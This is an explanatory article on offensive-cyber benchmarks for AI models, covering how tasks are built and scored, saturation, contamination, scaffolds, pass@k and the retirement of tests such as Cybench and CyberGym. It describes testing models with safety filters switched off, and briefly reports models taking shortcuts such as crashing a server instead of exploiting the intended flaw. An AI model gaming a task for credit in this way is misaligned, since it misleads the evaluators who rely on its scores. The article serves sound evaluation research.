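# Do tests of AI hacking ability stay predictive after harder tests replace them?

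## What would it mean for a hacking benchmark to stay predictive?

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether an AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data had included some of those flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company therefore built a new set from 20 flaws that had become public more recently.

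ExploitBench is an offensive-cyber benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score how well a model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers run such benchmarks before they release a model, and governments want results of their own. US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Models now master many of these tests within months, and evaluators then move to harder ones. How much anyone can still learn from the older scores depends on what the scores are supposed to predict, and people mean at least four different things by that.

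### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is input or code that takes advantage of it. A proof of concept falls between the two. It shows only that the weakness exists and that an outsider can reach it, often by making the program crash. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing proofs of concept from exploits, because a proof of concept does not establish that an attacker could do harm.

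A test that awards full marks for crashing a program can miss much of the difference between models' hacking abilities. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The eight publicly available models in its May 2026 results could routinely trigger crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of the program's execution, and only on one vulnerability. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model without a general release, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41.

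A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds it. (NIST, the US standards agency, also includes hardware and firmware in its glossary entry for *zero day attack*.) ExploitBench instead uses vulnerabilities that the maintainers have already fixed, and it gives the model the fix along with the vulnerable code.

Hacking benchmarks use several kinds of tasks. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by recovering a hidden string called the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out a multi-step attack, so it has to plan and recover from mistakes as well as solve each puzzle.

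A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop to work in, and the choice of scaffold can change the result. Lee and Brumley ran the models both in a common scaffold and in the model makers' own command-line tools. On one vulnerability, GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code in OpenAI's tool but stopped just short of that in the common scaffold. Limits on effort can also affect results. Lee and Brumley cap the number of turns a model may take rather than the time, because in another benchmark, ExploitGym, some models took about eight times as many turns as others within the same two hours.

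Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In their joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, warn that poor elicitation can understate what a model can do, and that elicitation fitted too closely to the test can also mislead. Evaluators acting in good faith can therefore get different scores for the same model on the same tasks, and a difference between results on an old test and a new one may partly reflect a difference in scaffolds.

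A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, includes the ability to develop zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The definition contains no benchmark score, so a score alone can't establish whether a model has reached the threshold.

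### Saturated, contaminated, faulty, superseded

These four words describe different troubles, though people often use "saturated" for any test that has stopped being useful.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are also near the attainable maximum. If the scores bunch together well below that maximum, the paper calls this stagnation, since a better model may still pull ahead.

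They also put a number on the bunching. Take the best score, s₁, and the score of the k-th best model, s_k (they normally use the fifth), and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s_k) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s_k(1 − s_k)/m ]

Here m is the square root of the number of tasks, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison. The saturation index is exp(−R²). It approaches 1 when the gap between the top models is small relative to the noise, and 0 when the top models are far apart. Of 60 general language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, so five models that all scored 10% would also get a value of 1, and someone still has to check where the benchmark's ceiling is.

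ExploitBench is an awkward case for this definition. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes the model as having saturated the benchmark. It also reports scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for hacking tasks, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With 41 tasks and the three models' scores instead of the usual five, the index comes to about 0.06, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as low. Both descriptions seem defensible, because the benchmark still separates Astra from older models but cannot separate it from a better one.

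Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. It can inflate any score, even one far below the ceiling, and it may help one model but not another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses "solution contamination" more broadly, to also include cases where a model finds a CTF walkthrough on the internet during the test.

A faulty test has errors in its tasks or grader, which can make scores too high or too low. CAISI found models that crashed a server on a hacking task instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability, a shortcut that can earn credit for the wrong skill. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that the test's public grader could not reliably trace a flaw to its source, which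 limited the scores models could reach. A hidden ceiling like this makes saturation easy to miss, because models' scores bunch together while the test still appears to have room for higher ones.

A superseded test is one that evaluators have replaced as their main measure. They may replace it for reasons other than its scores, and it may have measured earlier models well. OpenAI retired its internal CTF set and CVE-Bench, a test built on flaws in web applications, because models had saturated them. It also retired VulnLMP in favour of newer benchmarks and expert assessments, without calling it saturated. A saturated test can also remain in use, as ExploitBench does in OpenAI's current suite despite the perfect score.

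### Four claims about prediction

The International Network asks evaluators to decide in advance whether a test should predict a real-world outcome or measure an abstract ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows its framework from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, also has evaluators start by stating their claim and what it is about. For a benchmark that has a successor, "it is still predictive" could mean any of the following.

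The most modest claim is that the old test ranks models in the same order as the new one. Evidence against it would be two models that score clearly differently on both tests but rank in opposite orders. A tie on the old test is not a reversal, but it leaves the test unable to predict which of the two models will rank higher on the new one, and a saturated test produces many ties.

A stronger claim is that the old score predicts the level of the new one, at least roughly, so that someone who knows a model scored 80% on the old test can estimate its score on the replacement. This claim can fail even when both tests rank models in the same order. Two models with equal old scores and very different new ones would refute it, as would a formula fitted to some models that predicts the scores of others badly.

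Forecasters usually care about the trend in successive models' scores, which they extend to models that do not exist yet. Their prediction fails if later models score outside the range they gave beforehand. They have to give a range because "scores will rise" is nearly impossible to refute. Cheng and colleagues' results on SCONE-bench, a test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), show a partial failure. The simulated money that models could steal had doubled every 1.1 months for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For Anthropic's later models, with an updated set of tasks, it doubled every 0.7 months. Growth continued, but faster than before. Over six months, doubling every 1.1 months multiplies the total by about 44, while doubling every 0.7 months multiplies it by about 380.

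The remaining claim is that old scores forecast events outside the test, such as actual intrusions or the discovery of zero-days in software that people use. Researchers call this external validity. Evidence against the claim would include scores rising without a matching rise in such events, among models with comparable access and effort behind them, or serious attacks carried out with models that had scored poorly. A fair comparison is difficult because a lack of attacks may reflect good safeguards rather than weak models. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests cover "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities" and remain far from measuring danger in a real environment. His company sells more realistic testing, so he has an interest in the point. His objection is relevant to this claim but doesn't apply to the ranking claim.

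### Why one kind of prediction can survive without another

Suppose three invented models come out six months apart, and evaluators give each of them two tests of 50 tasks.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A (January) | 20 solved | 1 solved |
| B (July) | 48 solved | 5 solved |
| C (the next January) | 49 solved | 30 solved |

Both tests rank the models in the order A, B, C, so the old test still predicts the ranking. It doesn't predict how many new tasks C solves. A straight line through the results for A and B would predict about 5, but C solves 30. The old test's trend is also misleading, because progress on it seems to stop after July, which is when progress on the new test speeds up sharply. The table contains no evidence about events outside the tests, since none of the three models has attacked a real target.

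Even the ranking is reliable only in placing A last. One old task separates B from C, so a second run could easily swap them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly concludes that saturated benchmarks in general may still work as a coarse filter but become less reliable for fine ordering. If A's training data had been contaminated with the old puzzles and A had solved 49 of them, the old test would have failed as a coarse filter too.

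*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on narrow and realistic tasks. On the narrow tasks, Astra's average success rate was 100% against Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks, and 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra scored higher on both kinds of task, but it would have been hard to predict from the narrow scores that it would solve two and a half times as many of the realistic challenges. The comparison covers only two models, though, and two tests would rank two models in the same order half the time by chance.

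### Capability and risk

All these scores measure what a model can do under test conditions. Risk also depends on who can use the model and for what purpose, which safeguards stand in the way, and how well the targets are defended. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the field, Siddik (2026) accepts benchmarks as a working definition of "cyber-capable" but denies that they estimate real-world risk. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without production safeguards, but the version it launched refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, so ordinary customers do not get the configuration that scored 100%. A new way around those refusals would raise the risk without changing the score. Test targets can also be less well defended than real ones. In a FrontierCyber challenge that Astra solved, Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, and the exploit alone would not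 have fully compromised a browser in its ordinary configuration. Capability is still part of risk, and Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, although it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

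## How are the tasks built and scored?

To build a hacking task, evaluators decide what to give the model, what counts as success, and how much time and help to allow. Two benchmarks meant to test the same skill can differ on all three. The kinds of task below are listed roughly in the order evaluators adopted them, from quiz questions to searches of current software, but their periods of use overlap. OpenAI introduced its first cyber range in April 2025, two months before CyberGym appeared and more than a year before ExploitGym.

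### Knowledge questions and CTF challenges

In a knowledge test, the model answers questions about computer security and earns a point for each answer that matches the key. It never operates a computer, so the score doesn't measure any of the actions an attack requires. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing tests, which included both quizzes of this kind and CTF challenges, where the model has to act.

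In a CTF challenge, the model gets some files, a set of tools and often the address of a vulnerable server. It succeeds if it submits the right flag, which makes grading nearly automatic. Difficulty varies widely. One early set came from a contest for high-school students, and the researchers who compiled it needed 3.5 minutes per challenge on average. Elite live contests are much harder, and their challenges are new, so walkthroughs can't already be in the training data. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in several of these contests, and in one of the year's hardest it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

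OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) notes that CTFs test isolated technical skills along attack paths scripted in advance. They don't test whether a model can run a whole campaign, deceive people or adapt when a defender responds.

Cybench collects 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The model receives a short description and starter files for each challenge. In one example, it gets a web application's code containing a dummy flag and must attack the running server to get the real one. In each round, the model reads the task and its recent history, then writes a command. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine and adds the output to the history. In the original experiments, the model had 15 rounds and could see only the three most recent. The team also wrote a solution script for every task to confirm that it could be solved.

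Zhang and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This is a better measure than the points organisers assign beforehand, because it is based on how teams actually performed. It also predicted the models' results well. Without guidance, no model in 2024 solved any task with a first solve time above 11 minutes, while at least one model solved 73% of the tasks at or below that. But the first solve time comes from the fastest team, so an ordinary professional would probably need longer. Times from different competitions are also hard to compare because the competing teams differ.

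Since most tasks were too hard for the models of the day, the team also broke each one into subtasks, a series of questions that lead up to the flag (which file contains the weakness, and so on). That produces three scores:

- unguided performance, which is 1 if the model finds the flag with no subtasks and 0 otherwise
- subtask-guided performance, which is 1 if the model finds the flag after working through the earlier questions
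- subtask performance, which is the fraction of all the questions it answers correctly

In one run, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, and scored 1 on the guided measure and 0.8 on the subtask measure. The top model also depended on the measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on unguided performance with 17.5%, GPT-4o led on guided performance with 17.5%, and OpenAI's o1-preview led on subtask performance with 46.8%, despite solving only 10% of the tasks unguided. Testing whether Cybench predicts the ranking on a later test therefore requires choosing one of these measures first.

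### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

CTF authors plant their flaws, usually in small programs. To get closer to ordinary software, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym* from 1,507 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks.

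The model gets the code as it stood before the fix, a working copy of the program, and a short description of the flaw (the median is 24 words). The median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The model must write an input that triggers the flaw, and it can try inputs, read the error messages and revise. According to an earlier survey, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report.

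An input succeeds if it crashes the old version of the program but not the patched version. (Both versions contain sanitizers, which are added checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory.) An input that crashes both versions has probably hit some other flaw. Excluding such inputs keeps the score focused on the assigned vulnerability, but it also fails models for some real discoveries. During the experiments, Wang and colleagues collected 759 inputs that crashed patched versions, and the scorer counted all of them as failures. By tracing the ones that still crashed the latest software, the team found nine vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

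CyberGym can also run at four levels of help:

- at level 0 the model gets only the code
- at level 1, the standard setting, it also gets the description
- at level 2 it also gets a record of where the program crashed
- at level 3 it also gets the patch, which puts it in the position of an attacker who studies a published fix in order to attack people who haven't installed it yet

A high score at level 1 shows that a model can use a description of a flaw to cause a crash. It doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw unaided or done any harm with it. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, whereas many weaknesses in web applications, for instance, involve faulty logic and never cause a crash. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), fills part of the gap with 920 vulnerabilities that the model has to discover, prove and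 patch.

Because the vulnerabilities were public, models could have seen them in training. To check for this, CyberGym compares four models' success rates on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. None showed a statistically significant difference, but the check is fairly weak. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, and with only eight successes in the newer group, a real difference of that size could easily miss significance.

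### Developing exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as CyberGym, tests the next step after CyberGym. The model receives an input that already triggers a vulnerability and must turn it into a working exploit. The benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary applications, 185 in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of the application tasks come from CyberGym's collection, so the two benchmarks test different skills on some of the same flaws.

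The model gets the triggering input, the source code, a description of the flaw, and access to a running copy of the target. By default, it doesn't get the patch. The target holds a freshly generated flag that the model can't reach through any permitted route. To read the flag, the model has to run code of its choosing with privileges it shouldn't have.

An attempt counts as a success only if the model captures the flag using the assigned vulnerability. A second AI agent reads the full record of the attempt and judges whether the model did so or found an easier way in. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but the judging widened the gap, leaving Mythos Preview with 157 successes and GPT-5.5 with 120. Someone worried about attackers might prefer the flag count, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. Wang and colleagues chose the stricter count because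 it keeps the task the same for every model.

The two leaders, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were tested under different conditions. Anthropic collaborated on the Mythos Preview runs, which used an extra file of instructions that other models did not have. Only a Claude-based judge scored those runs, whereas two judges scored most of the other runs and people settled the disagreements. When checked against expert labels on 58 attempts, the Claude-based judge made two mistakes, both times passing an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Such mistakes might inflate Mythos Preview's total by a handful of tasks, which isn't enough to erase its lead of 37. The lead also depends on the mix of targets, because GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12.

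Nobody knows the maximum possible score on ExploitGym, because some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit and most tasks have no known solution. Between them, the models solved 239 tasks, including some solved in longer runs. As with SEC-bench Pro, not knowing the maximum could make it hard to tell when models have solved every task that can be solved.

The main runs leave out the standard defences that real software uses, such as shuffling the memory layout so that an attacker can't predict where things are. They also don't test finding the flaw, anything an intruder would do after gaining control, or any Windows or phone software.

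### Cyber ranges and real systems

On OpenAI's cyber ranges, the model starts with access to one machine and a goal. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes two scenarios, the larger of which imitates a small online retailer with a web shop, a server for building software and a cloud store that holds sensitive data. The model succeeds if it reaches the data. It has to find the weaknesses itself and work out an order of attack. OpenAI also tracked intermediate milestones, but warned that they measure progress only roughly because some important steps are hard to detect automatically.

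OpenAI's ranges have no defenders to watch the network or remove the model. The networks also contain less clutter than real workplace networks, so the right path is easier to spot.

The last kind of task has no planted weakness. CyberGym, for example, gave models the latest code of 431 projects with instructions to look for any flaw. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, and people checked each one by hand and confirmed 22 distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is close to a real attacker's research, but the result can't be expressed as a percentage because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. FrontierCyber, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, sets a fixed objective for each real system, so its results can be scored as a percentage.

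### Attempts, budgets, scaffolds and safeguards

Even on identical tasks, a score depends on how many tries the model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is:

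1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

Pass@1 and pass@10 scores cannot go in the same series. An old model with a pass@1 of 30% and a new model with a pass@10 of 97% could be equally good, but plotting those scores together would show a large improvement.

An evaluator can't convert between pass@1 and pass@10 using the averages alone, because the conversion requires the success rate on each task. For example, a model that solves 30% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest scores 30% on both measures. Pass@10 is more informative about an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, while pass@1 better reflects the position of an intruder who would be exposed by one failed attempt.

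Other conditions can affect scores as much. The table compares the same model's scores on the same tasks as those conditions change. The results come from Zhang and colleagues for Cybench, Wang and colleagues for CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues for ExploitGym.

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt → best of three | GPT-4o, Cybench | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Standard scaffold → fuller command line | GPT-4o, Cybench, best of three | 17.5% | 10.0% |
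| Standard scaffold → fuller command line | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Cybench, best of three | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Minimal → high reasoning effort | GPT-5, 300 CyberGym tasks | 7.7% | 22.0% |
| No description → description | GPT-4.1, CyberGym | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| Target's defences off → on | Claude Mythos Preview, ExploitGym | 157 solved | 45 solved |
| Safety filters off → on | GPT-5.5, ExploitGym | 120 solved | 0 solved |

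One Cybench task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so some of the Cybench differences may be luck. Still, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied in the standard scaffold, while Claude solved twice as many tasks in the other one. An evaluator who had tried only one scaffold would not have seen that the ranking changed with the scaffold.

A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write during an attempt (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one). Models that reason at length before acting need a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues first capped output at 2,000 tokens, found that o1-preview often returned nothing, and raised its cap to 32,768. Time limits have a similar effect. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then made almost no progress in a six-hour run. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the standard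 two hours. A limit can hold back a newer model even if it didn't affect an older one, so keeping the same budget across generations may make progress look slower than it is.

Hints can determine whether a test reveals any difference between models. In OpenAI's first range, o3 and o4-mini solved neither scenario unaided or with a rough plan of attack, but they solved both when given partial solution code. Every model scored zero unaided, so only the assisted runs showed that o3 and o4-mini were better than their predecessors.

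A low score on ExploitGym can mean that a model refused tasks or gave up early, as well as that it lacked the ability. The runs used special access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. When the filters were on, they usually stopped GPT-5.5 before it could take a single action. Switching them off doesn't remove refusals learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. In the records, Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable.

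### The break in OpenAI's CTF series

OpenAI's CTF results look like the long series that forecasters want. OpenAI reported that o1, given 12 attempts per task, solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the university ones and 13% of the professional ones. In April 2025, o3 solved 89%, 68% and 59%, again with 12 attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* gave OpenAI's figures as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

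In July 2025 OpenAI rebuilt the set of challenges, adding more recent ones and removing those that were trivial or tested nothing useful. The apparent large drop from o3 to GPT-5 comes mostly from this change. Even o3's worst earlier figure, on the professional challenges, is more than twice GPT-5's, but the two models performed about equally well when OpenAI ran both after the change, for GPT-5's system card. The rise from 27% to 76% could be real progress, provided that OpenAI ran the models behind both figures under the same conditions.

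OpenAI's described method for running the challenges had stayed much the same. For both o3 and GPT-5, it made 16 attempts at each task and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which doesn't make clear how it chose the 12. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), however, OpenAI stopped reporting the high-school challenges because they had become too easy to be informative. Dropping them would change an overall average even if the model and the remaining tasks stayed the same. If the three levels count equally, o3 averages 72% with the high-school level and 63.5% without it.

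OpenAI's range results contain a cleaner example, in which only the number of trials changed. ChatGPT agent, a model from July 2025, failed a simple scenario in all 16 of its original trials. In August OpenAI ran the scenario 30 times and the model solved it once, which the company attributed to the larger number of trials. That explanation is plausible, because if the true success rate is 1 in 30, the probability of 16 straight failures is (29/30)^16, or about 58%. But OpenAI's main measure for the range was pass@12, which is usually estimated as the share of all possible groups of 12 trials that include a success. With one success in 30 trials, that share is 12/30, so a single success raises the estimated score from 0% to 40%.

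## Why are these benchmarks retired, and how quickly?

Cybench, CyberGym and OpenAI's CTF set each went from hard to nearly saturated in 18 months or less, and saturation was the main reason evaluators moved on from all three. Contamination, faulty tasks and lack of realism can also end a test's usefulness. Contamination and faulty tasks also make it harder to tell whether a test is saturated.

### Cybench

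When Zhang and colleagues published Cybench in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of its 40 tasks unguided. Anthropic adopted the benchmark partly to compare its models with other developers'. The results below come from Anthropic's post *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) and the system cards it publishes with new models.

| Model | Released | Tasks run | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in several attempts |
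|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 37 | – | 35.9% (10 attempts) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37 | 60% | 76.5% (10 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 39 | 82% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37 | 93% | 100% (30 attempts) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 35 | 100% | 100% (10 attempts) |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 called Cybench saturated because the model succeeded on nearly every attempt. Anthropic had expected this from the trend in earlier scores, and it expected quick gains on other hacking benchmarks too. Two months later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models and said it was considering whether to keep reporting CTF results.

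Anthropic's other CTF challenges were nearing saturation at the same time. The company and its partners had designed a set to be substantially harder than public ones. Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 challenges across five categories at least once in 30 attempts, though that total also includes Cybench tasks.

Some Cybench scores later changed although the models had not. Opus 4.5 scored 82% on 39 tasks at its release and 79% on 37 tasks in the February card. In the April card it scored 89% on 35 tasks and Opus 4.6 scored 100%, according to Hugo Bowne's transcription of Anthropic's chart. Anthropic explained that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. The smaller set of tasks can't account for the whole change. If the 35 tasks were all among the earlier 37, dropping two tasks that Opus 4.6 nearly always failed would have raised its score only from 93% to about 98%. Cybench therefore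 probably had even less room for higher scores in February than Anthropic thought.

Scores from different publishers are even harder to compare. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's model card that Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 Cybench tasks, or 56%. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists the same model at 38%. A difference in the number of attempts might explain the gap, but a chart that included both figures would appear to show progress even though both scores are for the same model.

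### OpenAI's CTF set

Scores on OpenAI's rebuilt CTF set rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. OpenAI had retired the set as saturated by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

The research organisation Epoch AI reports in a review of public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), that the set's challenges are a filtered subset of NYU CTF Bench, a collection of CTF tasks, and that OpenAI mostly runs only the professional ones. Epoch AI treats the sets before and after the rebuild as two separate tests, which avoids the false drop between o3 and GPT-5.

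OpenAI's scoring method also brings the ceiling closer. On its pass@12 measure, a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 93%:

1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 0.93

If all the challenges were equally hard, 76% on this measure would correspond to an 11% success rate per attempt. The challenges vary in difficulty, so the true average is probably higher. A model can saturate a set scored this way while still failing most attempts. Scoring single attempts would have kept the set informative for longer, at least about reliability.

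### CyberGym

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of the vulnerabilities at level 1, the standard setting. The security company depthfirst gives that figure in its post *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. In October 2025, Anthropic reported 28.9% for Sonnet 4.5 under the public leaderboard's spending limit of $2 per task. With no limit and 30 attempts per task, the model reached 66.7%, at about $45 per task. Anthropic argued that the larger budget was more realistic because few attackers would stop at $2.

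By April 2026 Mythos Preview had scored 83% with one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, against 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic mentions no $2 limit for these runs, so part of the rise from 28.9% may come from a bigger budget. The 67% is also uncertain, because Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6 following a later correction. That would cut Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9.

When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results, it said that CyberGym and work on real code reflect a model's ability better than CTF challenges do. In June, Epoch AI judged CyberGym essentially saturated. depthfirst reports that several companies now claim scores above 90%, and it urges the industry to stop using CyberGym's level 1 as its primary measure. depthfirst has built its own evaluation, so it has something to gain from the change, but Epoch AI reached much the same conclusion.

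depthfirst's objection is to level 1 in particular, where the model gets a description of the flaw. It recommends the successor, CyberGym-E2E, as far more representative of security work, while noting that the new test covers a limited range of programming languages and types of flaw.

### The other reasons for retirement

Contamination can make a test look saturated when it isn't. Cybench's challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and Opus 4.6's training data includes public web pages up to May 2025, so the model could well have seen solutions to some of them. Nobody has shown how much this helped. Anthropic said it set Cybench aside because it was saturated.

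Writing new challenges is one way to check for contamination. In less than a year, Claude models went from solving under a quarter of InterCode-CTF, a public set of high-school challenges, to solving nearly all of it. Anthropic wrote new challenges that could not have been in the training data, and concluded that the improvement was genuine. Live competitions serve the same purpose, and Anthropic has entered Claude in several.

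Evaluators who suspect contamination can keep a test's design and build new tasks, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench. A saturated test needs harder tasks, because models would also score near the maximum on new tasks of the same difficulty.

Faulty tasks can make a test look as if it still has room to measure improvement when it doesn't, as grading errors did for Cybench. In CyberGym, depthfirst found descriptions that did not match the patch or the reference answer, and correct-looking attempts that failed because of quirks in the grading software. Evaluators can repair some of these faults, but a repair may show that the test no longer has that room because the remaining failures were grading errors.

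Critics can also fault a test for being unrealistic, even if no model has come close to solving it. Level 1 of CyberGym doesn't test whether a model can find an unknown flaw, decide whether an attacker could reach it, or fix it without breaking the program. It doesn't measure false alarms either, although a security team has to spend time on each one. depthfirst wants evaluations to cover all of these. Realism and saturation both played a part at Anthropic, which had already shifted most of its attention from "gamified benchmarks" to real software when Mythos Preview solved nearly all of the company's CTF challenges.

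### When the highest possible score is below 100%

A model can reach 100% only if every task has a solution and the grader accepts every correct one. Cybench's solution scripts confirm that its tasks can be solved, but Epoch AI had to estimate the highest achievable score for CyberGym and ExploitGym.

It found that about 5% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to identify the intended flaw, so it set the maximum at 95% and rescaled the scores. This raises Mythos Preview's score from 83% to about 87%. The model failed about 255 of the 1,507 tasks, and about 75 tasks have vague descriptions. If the model failed all of those, only about 180 of its failures could reflect a lack of ability.

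Epoch AI suspects that even 95% is too high. The instructions do not make clear that a model must use only the flaw described. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported that the best models cause a crash on at least 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts. Some models may therefore have lost points because they followed the instructions as they understood them but crashed the program through a different flaw.

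ExploitGym's developers privately told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities could be exploited with the standard defences off. Epoch AI used the midpoint, 65%, as the maximum score, which is about 584 of the 898 tasks. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all the tasks and 27% of those 584. Maximums of 60% and 70% would give 29% and 25%, so the choice matters little for now, and Epoch AI says its results hold for any maximum of at least 50%. The estimate will matter more as models improve. A model with 539 successes would have solved every exploitable task if the true maximum is 60%, but would have about 90 left if it is 70%.

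These faults also make small differences between top scores hard to interpret. depthfirst warns that the difference between 90% and 95% on CyberGym may reflect tuning to the benchmark rather than better hacking. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 1,507 tasks five points is about five standard errors. But a large number of tasks doesn't remove an error that affects the same tasks every time. If one company learns which flaw the grader checks for when a description is vague, its system will score higher on every run without being any more useful to an attacker or a defender.

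### What a perfect score establishes

On a small test, chance is the bigger problem. Suppose that a model fails a share p of all tasks of a certain kind, and an evaluator draws 40 of them at random. The model solves all 40 with probability (1 − p)^40. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

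A perfect score on 40 tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks. For the 35 Cybench tasks that Mythos Preview attempted, it is about 8%. Lowering it to 1% would require a perfect score on about 300 tasks.

Repeated attempts don't solve this problem. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts at Cybench, ten at each of 35 tasks. That is good evidence that it would keep solving those tasks, but much weaker evidence that it would solve a new one, because repeated attempts at a task mostly provide information about that task.

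Anthropic ran into a similar problem with a newer test on the Firefox 147 browser. The model received crashes in 50 categories and had to turn one into a working exploit. It made five attempts starting from each category, 250 in total, but almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still outperformed earlier models, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet 4.6 had been spending its effort on the two best bugs but failing to exploit them. Treating the 250 attempts as independent tasks would greatly overstate how much the test covered.

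The 7% limit also depends on the tasks being a random sample. Cybench's 40 tasks were chosen from four competitions, and Anthropic left out five of them because of infrastructure problems, which may be related to the tasks' difficulty. Most importantly, the limit applies only to similar tasks, so a model with a perfect Cybench score could still fail every task on a harder test.

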